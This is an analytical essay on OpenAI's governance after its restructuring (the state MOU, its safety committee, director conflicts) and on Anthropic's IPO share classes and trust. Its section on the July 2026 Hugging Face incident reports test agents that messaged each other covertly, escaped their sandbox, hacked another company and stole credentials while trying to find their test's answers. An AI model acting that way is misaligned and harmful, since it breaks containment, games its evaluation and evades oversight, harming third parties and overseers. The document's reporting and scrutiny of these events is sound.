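Both the mission-only clause and the committee's approval right apply only to "safety and security", a term the MOU does not define. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had still not said publicly how it interpreted the term. The group asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's Pentagon contract, a borderline case.

Signing a contract with a large customer is usually ordinary business. If OpenAI treats the Pentagon deal that way, its directors can balance the public's interests against the revenue, and the deal does not need approval from the Foundation's committee. The committee may already have reviewed the model before its general release.

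But a military customer may use the same model in ways that create new dangers. A mistake that would annoy an office worker could kill someone in a military operation, and the customer might want the model to carry out requests it would otherwise refuse. The MOU covers safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", which is broad enough to include such risks. The description of the committee's role is narrower ("model development and deployment"), but supplying a model to the armed forces is deployment in the usual sense of the word.

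The most sensible reading treats the contract's price, length and payment terms as business matters, and its permitted uses and technical safeguards as safety matters. Directors would still find this hard to apply, because the revenue may be why they are considering weaker safeguards. To follow the clause, they would have to decide on the safeguards first, without considering the contract's revenue, and then accept losing the deal if the Pentagon rejected those safeguards.

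The MOU also does not specify who determines whether the clause covers a decision. The company's managers will usually make that judgment first, and they have a commercial reason to call a decision ordinary business. Because the clause covers all the committee's decisions, the committee might be able to bring a contract under it by reviewing the contract, but only if it hears about the contract in time. This is one reason Kolter's access to board meetings matters.

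The clause probably doesn't cover some subjects at all. Not For Private Gain says it should have explicitly covered lobbying. A lab that persuaded legislators to drop a testing requirement could increase the danger from many future models, but its directors would probably be free to consider how much money the lab would save.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company or in the company's mission, a significant reduction in its own Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Delaware also receives advance notice of major changes in governance. California can hire experts to study such a change at the Foundation's expense.

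The 21-day notice gives the officials time to act, but it does not give them a veto. If Bonta objected, he would have to negotiate or ask a court to intervene. The rule does not cover model releases. To learn about OpenAI's work, Bonta's office meets members of a Foundation committee twice a year and senior company staff at least quarterly. The company must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, which is stricter than the general rule for PBCs.

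A San Francisco court would hear any dispute over the MOU, and neither side can end it alone. The MOU sets no fines, and the public, which is not a party to it, has no stated right to enforce it.

The attorneys general have authority over less of the business than they did under the old structure, because the charity they supervise no longer manages the whole company. If the SSC approved a dangerous release for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could act against the Foundation's directors. But if the company's directors gave the public too little weight in an ordinary business decision, it would mostly be up to shareholders to sue. According to Not For Private Gain, oversight may nevertheless become more active in practice, because the attorneys general now have specific promises to check and regular meetings at which to ask about them.

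### Was the result an improvement?

OpenAI's opponents mostly agree that the final terms are much better than the 2024 proposal. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions and calls the result "a substantial improvement". But it also concludes that, compared with the 2019 rules, the restructuring "plainly does not advance its charitable mission", because the nonprofit no longer manages the company directly and the mission no longer has general priority.

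The consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, calling the restructuring "impermissible". Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) describes important unanswered questions about the safeguards and reports that OpenAI did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked how it would keep the Foundation independent.

OpenAI defends the new structure as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". It cites the need to raise money and recruit staff, and says the Foundation will have more to spend as the company grows. OpenAI's board approved the terms unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), board chair Bret Taylor acknowledged that discussions with the two states had changed the plan. OpenAI therefore deserves only part of the credit for the safeguards it now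 praises, some of which its first proposal would have removed.

A better defence of the restructuring is that the 2019 rules were weaker in practice than on paper, as the old board's defeat in November 2023 showed. A future board would at least have the support of written agreements with two states. But the 20 concessions don't stop staff from threatening to leave or a large company from offering to hire them all, which is how the old board lost. Employees also now own shares with no cap on their value.

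### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk challenged OpenAI's transformation in court. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, puts the amount at stake at $150 billion. Musk asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charity and for Altman to lose his seat on its board. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim.

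OpenAI won the case because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the jury did not need to decide whether his claims were otherwise justified. The verdict therefore does not establish whether OpenAI kept its promises, whether its leaders betrayed a charitable trust, or whether the nonprofit received enough for what it gave up. A successful appeal would first have to overturn the finding that Musk was late, and resolving those questions would probably still require another trial.

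The verdict also does not bind the attorneys general. Bonta had declined to join Musk's lawsuit. His decision not to oppose the restructuring depended on OpenAI having given his office accurate and complete information. He also reserved all his rights in the MOU, so California could still go to court if that information proved false.

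## How has OpenAI handled conflicts since the restructuring?

California took OpenAI to court in November 2026 over a cyberattack, not over the terms of the restructuring. In July, models that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and hacked another company. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety, which is close to the claim that owning shares makes a lab's leaders hasty.

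Critics also object that several of OpenAI's leaders own or run companies that do business with it. This problem is separate from the conflict between shareholders and the public. Shareholders lose if OpenAI overpays a supplier that a director partly owns, but they may gain from a hasty release that endangers the public. A bad deal with a supplier is therefore weak evidence of how carefully OpenAI releases models, although the same person can face both temptations.

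### Who sits on both boards

The OpenAI Foundation had eight directors when the restructuring closed, and Zico Kolter was the only one without a seat on the company's board. The Foundation now has eleven directors. Nine of them also sit on the company's board, and the other two, Kolter and Paul Christiano, have no vote there.

Two of the three newcomers are bankers. David Vélez runs Nubank, a digital bank in Latin America, and Robin Vince runs BNY, an American financial company. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that they would join both boards and admitted that its models had carried out the attack. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connects their appointment with a possible stock market listing in 2027.

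Christiano, an AI safety researcher and government adviser, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September. The Foundation also put him on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment gave the Foundation the second director of its own that the MOU required, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the timing was a public relations move after the attack. That may be true, but Christiano has the same vote as any other Foundation director.

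On the Foundation board, the nine overlapping directors can easily outvote the other two. The SSC is more evenly divided. Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel, and every member except Kolter was an overlapping director. Those members included Adam D'Angelo and the retired general Paul Nakasone, according to Inside Philanthropy. Unless somebody has left, Christiano is the fifth member, and two of the five, Kolter and Christiano, have no duties as directors of the company.

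### What directors earn and own

OpenAI's directors apparently worked unpaid before the restructuring. Its tax form for 2024 reports that the nonprofit spent a total of $14,076 on salaries and benefits. Grantable, a website that republishes charities' filings, shows $12,933 going to the treasurer and secretary and lists no pay for any director.

Those figures cover only the nonprofit, in a year when the company had no separate board. Large companies usually pay their outside directors, often partly in shares, so OpenAI Group may do so now. It is also unclear whether the independent directors own OpenAI shares. OpenAI said in 2023 that its independent directors held none, but only D'Angelo remains from that group, and the agreements with the two states don't forbid independent directors from owning shares.

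Critics of OpenAI's board can show that nine directors serve two organisations, but not how many of them would gain financially if the share price rose, which is a large gap in their case. A stock market listing should close it, because American securities rules require a company to disclose what its directors earn and own. OpenAI filed its first listing documents confidentially in June 2026, so outsiders can't check this yet.

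### A charity that owns OpenAI stock

The Foundation owns many shares in OpenAI, even if none of the directors owns any. It had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. By the end of the year, its interests in OpenAI were worth $167 billion, making it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

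Nearly all of that wealth depends on OpenAI. The Foundation held $140.2 billion of the company's stock, not counting its rights to further shares, so a 10% fall in the price would cost it about $14 billion. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. The loss would equal about 14 years of spending at that minimum rate.

A director who wants to fund disease research has an unselfish reason to protect the share price, and may find this bias harder to recognise than greed. Not For Private Gain reports that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If other directors see the Foundation the same way, they will be inclined to judge it by how much money it can give away.

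The Foundation could reduce this exposure by selling some of its shares and investing the money elsewhere, and it would keep its power to appoint OpenAI's directors. However, a large sale just before a listing would probably alarm other investors, and it would leave the Foundation with fewer ordinary votes to stop shareholders from removing a director.

### Deals with companies that directors own or run

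Musk's lawsuit forced OpenAI to hand over documents about its leaders' other investments. Altman had more than $2 billion in about nine companies that have done business with OpenAI, according to a court filing cited in the *Report Card*. The table combines the *Report Card*'s findings with those of Not For Private Gain.

| Director | Outside interest | Connection with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | About $1.7 billion in Helion, a nuclear fusion company | Talks about selling OpenAI electricity |
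| Sam Altman and Adam D'Angelo | Shares in Cerebras, a chip maker | A $20 billion contract with OpenAI |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora | Its chatbot platform, Poe, is a major customer |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, an AI start-up | Builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | The investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners | A partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez and Robin Vince | Run Nubank and BNY | Customers |

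Not For Private Gain counts six of OpenAI's ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to the company or its market. This count makes the ties look more alike than they are. BNY is a huge bank that buys OpenAI's products, and a price increase would barely affect it. A $20 billion order, however, could transform a chip maker and greatly increase the value of Altman's and D'Angelo's shares.

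OpenAI signed the Cerebras contract about two months after the memorandum of understanding. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also owned Cerebras shares. He has a further link to Altman's investments through a stake in Altman's family office, which Altman gave him in 2017. The stake was worth $10 million at the time, Khaleej Times reported.

A stake in a supplier like Cerebras is legally a conflict of interest, but disclosure and good-faith approval by most of the other directors would protect the contract. The *Report Card* does not mention whether either of them recused themselves from the decision. Recusal would only partly address Altman's conflict because, as chief executive, he would still be in charge of the people who negotiated and recommended the contract.

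OpenAI's conflicts have drawn official scrutiny. The House Oversight Committee opened an investigation in May 2026. Ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists. They argued that state pension funds would in effect be "forced buyers", because the pooled funds they invest in would hold OpenAI's shares, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate the Cerebras contract. These steps don't establish that OpenAI overpaid anyone.

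EyesOnOpenAI is probably also behind the *Report Card*, whose website refers to a letter that "we" sent to Bonta in May 2026, the same month the coalition wrote to him. The coalition consists of more than 60 Californian civic groups, according to the Economic Security Project, and has long wanted an independent charity to control the nonprofit's assets. The *Report Card*'s grades are an opponent's opinion, though many of the facts about outside holdings come from court documents.

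These holdings also have some bearing on safety, because a long pause in training would reduce OpenAI's need for chips and electricity, which could hurt Cerebras and Helion. Altman therefore has a financial interest in OpenAI's growth even though he owns almost none of the company. If his $2 billion in related companies fell by 10%, he would lose $200 million, far less than Brockman would lose if OpenAI's value fell by 10%.

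D'Angelo's position is more sensitive because he sits on the committee that can halt a release. Nobody has shown that his Cerebras shares influenced his work there, and the level of concern depends heavily on the size of his holding.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. It leaves out or removes some safeguards during such tests, and it was relying on a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to contain the models.

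Warning signs appeared two months earlier, according to a timeline that Not For Private Gain compiled from OpenAI's technical report and press coverage. By 12 May, AI agents, or models working on tasks by themselves, were leaving each other messages on an improvised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. A team noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI accidentally wiped the message board while repairing the server, and restarted the tests three days later.

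The agents soon found another way to communicate and got back onto the internet. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, taking more than 17,000 actions. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. They were trying to find the answers to their own test, according to the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI discovered that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face detected the attack and reported it to the FBI.

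The decisions of 27 June and 7 July are the most relevant to the argument about shares. OpenAI's staff had signs of danger and could have stopped the tests to investigate, which would have taken time, but they continued. OpenAI has software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but later acknowledged that it had not run it on these tests.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that favours growth and rapid development. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the July attack was part of a long series of failures, which makes an honest mistake a less convincing explanation. But many of these incidents may have been minor, and Bonta complains that OpenAI has refused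 to provide details of all of them.

A simpler explanation is that the staff misjudged the danger. The people who thought the tests could continue on 27 June did not know an attack on Hugging Face would follow. Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Those cases were less serious and resulted from setup errors, such as leaving a model connected to the internet. They still suggest that labs with quite different owners were struggling to contain models that had become very good at hacking.

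Internal messages could help distinguish between the two explanations. For example, a manager's message saying that the tests had to continue because of a launch date would be strong evidence of commercial pressure. Bonta has subpoenaed OpenAI, but he says it has sent him little beyond public statements and a few dozen redacted communications. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes him as accusing the company of "stonewalling". The lawsuit may eventually force OpenAI to produce more.

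Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for breach of the MOU. This makes his task easier because he can try to show that OpenAI misled and endangered the public without having to prove that any director was thinking about the share price. He could also win without a court deciding how to apply the rule that directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions.

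### Safety teams and departures

According to the *Report Card*, OpenAI has dissolved four safety-focused teams in about two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Critics cite this as evidence that commercial goals are crowding out safety.

OpenAI closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024, when its investors' returns were still capped and the mission still had legal priority. The switch to ordinary shares came later, so it can't have caused those closures, although by the end of 2024 OpenAI was already planning to replace the caps.

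According to Lopatto and Field (2026), Kolter testified in May 2026 that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety and that other teams had taken over some of the dissolved teams' research. Moving researchers into product teams can give them more influence over what the company releases, or it can leave nobody free to work on dangers that are still a few years away, and a head count doesn't show which.

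OpenAI's closure of its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack is harder to defend. Kolter had testified that the team dealt with the company's rules on dangerous capabilities. The head of safety systems announced his departure in the same period. OpenAI was reorganising its safety staff just as its models were becoming harder to contain, though neither event shows what its leaders were thinking.

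However, Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees warning that rapid progress could lead to a catastrophic loss of control very soon. The current employees spoke publicly even though they probably own shares. OpenAI's old exit terms, which put departing employees' shares at risk if they criticised the company, would have made such a warning much more expensive.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

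OpenAI's strongest evidence that it will put safety ahead of profit is its decision to slow the development of Astra, a model it was about to release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, the most serious level in its Preparedness Framework. It slowed development until it had better safeguards and voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

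On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It had also delayed its largest planned run of this kind, which restarted on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company stopped training and testing its most capable models altogether from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

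The Verge's *OpenAI hit the brakes. Now what?* lists reasons OpenAI might have preferred to keep going, including its planned listing and competition from Anthropic and Chinese labs. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's revenue stayed at about $50 billion a year between September and November, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal forecasts. Nothing links that shortfall to the pauses, but it suggests they were harder for OpenAI to afford.

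It is unclear who ordered either pause. The chief executive or a delegate makes the first decision on a release, and the SSC can then require more safeguards or a delay. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework, which managers apply, required the August slowdown. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the need to understand what new models can do. Managers therefore probably made the decision, though the SSC may have pressed for it.

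It matters whether management or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) ordered the pauses. Most senior managers at OpenAI own valuable shares, so their choosing to pause would be direct evidence against the claim that shareholders won't delay a profitable model. If the SSC imposed the pauses, that would show almost the opposite, because OpenAI would have needed people outside management to make it stop.

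Even if managers chose to pause, they may have been protecting the share price. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), by August OpenAI had publicly admitted to a serious hacking incident, and Iowa's attorney general was leading a coalition of 15 states that demanded an explanation. A second attack could have brought lawsuits and perhaps ruined the stock market listing. A shareholder who cared only about money might well have accepted a two-week delay to avoid that risk.

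The Astra slowdown is somewhat better evidence of caution than the others. Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI acted on the results of its own tests before the model harmed anyone. OpenAI was also keeping a promise that California would have struggled to enforce. The state can fine a lab for breaking the safety framework it publishes under state law, but Not For Private Gain notes that the version OpenAI publishes under that law leaves out its commitment to stop developing a model with critical abilities. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for OpenAI, which earns that much in about eleven minutes.

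Critics still have grounds for complaint. OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework to update its safeguards before any model reached the critical level, but it drew them up after Astra had probably reached that level. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, also accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some work but neither was stopping.

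In October, Altman said that OpenAI would put its mission before its share price, and that if the price dropped, "then it falls", Dina reported. That is easy to say before the company is listed, but once it is, investors will react to a pause within minutes and employees will see how much it has cost them.

### Has the safety committee used its power?

Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for more information before a "final review" had also caused delays many other times. He added that nobody had resisted.

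His testimony also helps clarify whether OpenAI can release a model if the committee does nothing, which the company's public documents leave open. If a request for information is enough to hold up a release, OpenAI seems in practice to wait until the committee has finished.

But Kolter did not name the models or explain the reasons for the delays. He had chaired the committee since 2024, so one or both delays may have happened before the restructuring. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays they could easily accept. A better test would be a long delay to an important product that management badly wanted to release.

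In 2025 Kolter said the committee's job covered the "entire swath" of safety and security issues, including chatbots that damage people's mental health. The committee is small for such a large task. In the 2024 filing that Grantable reproduces, OpenAI reported that its directors each worked five hours a week. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help with oversight, although it had hired people to give away money.

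The Hugging Face incident showed that a committee that reviews finished models before release can miss dangers that arise during testing. The SSC's authority also covers development, but it could have intervened in June only if somebody had told it about the escaped agents, and it is unclear whether anyone did. If managers kept the warnings from the committee, they were at fault. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, directors with a duty only to the mission made the same misjudgment as employees who owned shares.

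OpenAI said afterwards that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the investigation. That is reasonable unless the committee already knew about the earlier problems, in which case it would partly be investigating itself.

### What critics want changed

Critics want more directors who serve only the Foundation, and the *Report Card* treats two out of eleven as the bare minimum. OpenAI can answer that it met the MOU's deadline and that directors who sit on both boards understand the business better.

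A majority of Foundation-only directors would require six out of eleven. Changing the Safety and Security Committee would be much easier. If it has five members, replacing one director who sits on both boards with a Foundation-only director would mean that most of its members had no duties to the company's investors. Foundation-only members could still be well informed, because Kolter and Christiano can already attend the company's board meetings.

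Not For Private Gain also calls for separate staff for the SSC and an independent chief executive for the Foundation, who would help supervise the company as well as give away money. Under the MOU, the company must supply the Foundation with the people and resources it needs, but staff on loan from the company would be checking their own managers' work. The Foundation can afford to hire its own staff, since twenty experts at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, or 2% of the $1 billion it planned to spend. Taylor's description of the Foundation as a grantmaking body suggests that its leaders do not see this as a priority.

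The last main demand is for more disclosure before OpenAI sells shares to the public. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to explain what it counts as a safety decision, when the SSC has asked for delays, what the committee knew about the escaped agents, and whether the committee will keep its powers after OpenAI lists. OpenAI could answer much of this by publishing the board resolution and the contract that set out the committee's authority.

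OpenAI has become more open in some respects. It published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack in August, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research released an independent investigation the same day. In September it reported further incidents and set up a process for disclosing them. It also asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, for stricter safety rules, including independent audits and shutdown controls. The *Report Card* objects that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary, and Bonta's complaint about the missing records shows how much a company can withhold while publishing detailed reports.

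A stock market listing would force OpenAI to disclose its directors' shareholdings and its deals with their companies, but probably not which models the SSC had asked it to delay. The public knows about the first two delays only because Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit.

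## How independent is Anthropic's board of its shareholders?

Anthropic sold shares to the public before OpenAI did, so it has already had to publish much of what OpenAI still keeps private. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The documents it filed for the sale show that its seven founders, who are large shareholders, have a great deal of power over its board, while outside investors have almost none.

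Returns are uncapped, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees may not own Anthropic shares, can elect four of the seven directors.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, describes five classes of common stock. The public could buy only Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's money |
|---|---|---|---|
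| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes four directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | None |

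The trust holds the only Class T share, which elects four directors but has no vote on general matters. The founders hold the only Class F share, which has a majority in nearly every other shareholder vote, including the election of the remaining three directors. Together, the trust and the founders can therefore elect the whole board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they generally can't affect any result "regardless of how they vote" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

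The founders' share keeps 50.1% of the votes however many other shares exist, so selling more stock doesn't reduce their voting power. Amazon and Google, which both sell Anthropic computing power, get no say through their Class N shares. Microsoft has more power at OpenAI, where investors would need Microsoft's votes to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes.

The trust is the unusual part of Anthropic's design, since founder control is common in technology companies. Lichtenberg, citing data compiled by finance professor Jay Ritter, reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders with no unusual concern about safety also like to keep control, so the founders' share isn't evidence of such concern.

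### Who chooses the seven directors

In late October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four board seats, with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair; and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Investors had elected Razavi before the listing, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

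With one seat empty, the trust's directors made up half of the board, three of six. According to loops, the chief executive broke ties under the rules in force earlier that month, so Dario Amodei could have won any vote in which the trust's three directors opposed the other three. Anthropic rewrote its rules for the listing, so the tie-break may have changed, but the trust still needs a fourth director to outvote the rest of the board.

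Anthropic's board has a check on the trust, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. When the trust nominates this person, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

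So the trust and the founders can each count on choosing three directors. If the trust and the nominating committee disagreed about the seventh, the staff would decide. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, which is allowed because Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from the usual rule on independent members. A founder therefore helps decide whether to challenge the trust's choice.

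OpenAI's employees forced out most of its board in 2023, although they had no formal vote. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote, presumably through their Class E shares. Employees would therefore break a deadlock between the trust and management. Class E shares pay nothing, but employees also receive ordinary equity, so they gain when the share price rises. They may still care more about safety than other shareholders do, since many chose Anthropic for its mission.

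Employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). This stops people who leave for a rival from voting on Anthropic's board. The rule wouldn't discourage a mass departure like the one OpenAI's staff threatened, because people who left would lose only a vote.

### Can shareholders override the trust?

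When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It presented this as a safeguard in case the untried design went wrong.

Accounts differ on what it currently takes to override the trust. Before Anthropic published the trust agreement, loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several share classes, so loops presumed that the power to dissolve the trust was in the trust agreement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Another account puts the threshold for overriding the trust at 85% of voting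 power.

These accounts may describe different powers. An 85% vote could apparently rewrite or abolish the trust, while the founders and employees together could overrule the trust on the designated director. The second power is narrower, but it might be enough to decide who controls the board.

If the founders' special share counted in the vote, the founders would hold 50.1% and need another 34.9%, or about 70% of the remaining votes, to reach an 85% threshold. Outside investors could not reach it without the founders, because all the Class A shares together would have only 49.9%. On either account, investors can't remove the trust by themselves, and the founders are the shareholders most able to weaken it.

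### What the trustees could do about a dangerous model

Anthropic says in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says that the trust can stop company decisions, but the trust can do so only through the directors it elects.

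Suppose the trustees learned that Anthropic planned to release a model they thought dangerous. They could advise management to wait. If management refused, they could urge the board to order a delay, but the directors they elected would be free to disagree. Their last resort would be to replace those directors, but unless the release was months away, the model would probably be out before the new directors first met.

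The trustees might also hear about a release too late. The trust is entitled to advance notice of some key board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. But executives normally decide on releases, so the trust may not be notified of a release that never goes to the board.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release itself, but most of its members probably also sit on the company's board and so have divided duties. Anthropic gave a weaker power to people without such divided duties.

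A trust-appointed majority could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, which is the strongest pressure any board can apply. But the founders could use their special share to keep him on the board in one of the three seats they fill. The new chief executive would then run a company in which Amodei's colleagues held the largest voting bloc.

### What the founders stand to gain

Lichtenberg reports that each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares when Anthropic filed its prospectus. At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion, and all seven founders' shares are worth about $139 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would leave them with about $4 billion each.

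Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares into a charitable Public Benefit Fund. Lichtenberg puts this at about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. Each founder therefore owns roughly 1.4%. Together the founders own about 10% and control 50.1% of the general votes. After giving away what they pledged, they will own about 2% and still control 50.1% of those votes.

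These holdings matter far more to the founders than their pay does. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. A 0.1% change in the share price moves the value of his holding by more than that. The stock closed at $88.91 on 20 November (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026), which made each founder about $1.4 billion richer on paper than at the offer price.

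The pledge reduces the conflict of interest for a founder who cares somewhat about outsiders. In section two's worked example, the uncapped investor would choose to delay if they weighed outsiders' losses at least 30% as heavily as their own. If that investor had promised 80% of the money to charity and cared only about the rest, their extra gain from release would be a fifth as large, and a weight of 6% would be enough for them to delay.

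The pledge makes no difference to someone who ignores outsiders entirely, because giving away 80% shrinks the payoffs from delaying and releasing by the same proportion. It also makes no difference to someone who values the charities' money as highly as their own. A founder who hopes to fund disease research has the same unselfish reason as an OpenAI Foundation director to want a high share price.

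The founders can give shares away without necessarily losing votes. They keep the special share regardless of what else they own. Rijo also found two contracts in the prospectus under which Dario Amodei votes the Anthropic shares held by two charities. The charities can't revoke these contracts.

The trust's ban on owning shares does not apply to Anthropic's directors. Two of the six directors in October were founders with about $20 billion each, and Razavi works for a firm that invests in Anthropic. At least three directors would therefore have a financial reason to approve a risky release. Delaware law would not treat the founders' shares as a conflict of interest.

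### When the founders leave

The founders' special share belongs to the Founder LLC, whose seven members are the Amodei siblings, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan. The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of these members for 90 days. At least five of the seven would have to leave first, so the arrangement could last for decades.

Public investors would then elect three directors, and their votes would matter for the first time. KSL reports that the directors would be divided into three groups of similar size with three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year, so investors still couldn't change the board quickly. American companies once used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large ones have abandoned it.

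The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust's power would grow as the founders left. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company eventually. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to its mission acquires the share. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, though these leave them wide freedom.

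### Pressure that needs no votes

Investors who can't vote can still refuse to provide more money, but this threatens Anthropic less than most start-ups because it could survive for a long time without another investor. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and Zinner reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a simultaneous private share sale.

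Anthropic could not comfortably survive a long fall in revenue, because it has promised to spend about $800 billion on computing power, more than three times its cash. It must pay whether or not it has a new model to sell, so a pause could be very expensive even if every shareholder supported it.

Anthropic's suppliers are also its lenders and shareholders. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes in place of rent for chips, according to Rijo, and it bought about $1 billion of stock at the listing. Google bought about $10 billion. Google can also make some of its promised financing depend on Anthropic's revenue, though Anthropic has redacted the revenue targets in the public documents. If a safety delay caused Anthropic to miss a target, Google might not have to provide that money, even if no one had voted against the delay.

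Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors might pay less for the stock because the company must consider the public as well as shareholders, but the stock rose after the sale. Investors may think the mission is good for business, or that it won't cost them much. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience. Investors who accept heavy spending on growth might be less patient if Anthropic refuses to sell a model.

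Anthropic's prospectus refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and tells investors that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public's. A shareholder would therefore struggle to argue later that they hadn't been warned. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety, because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as it can. If that is right, investors may be angrier when a costly safety decision comes.

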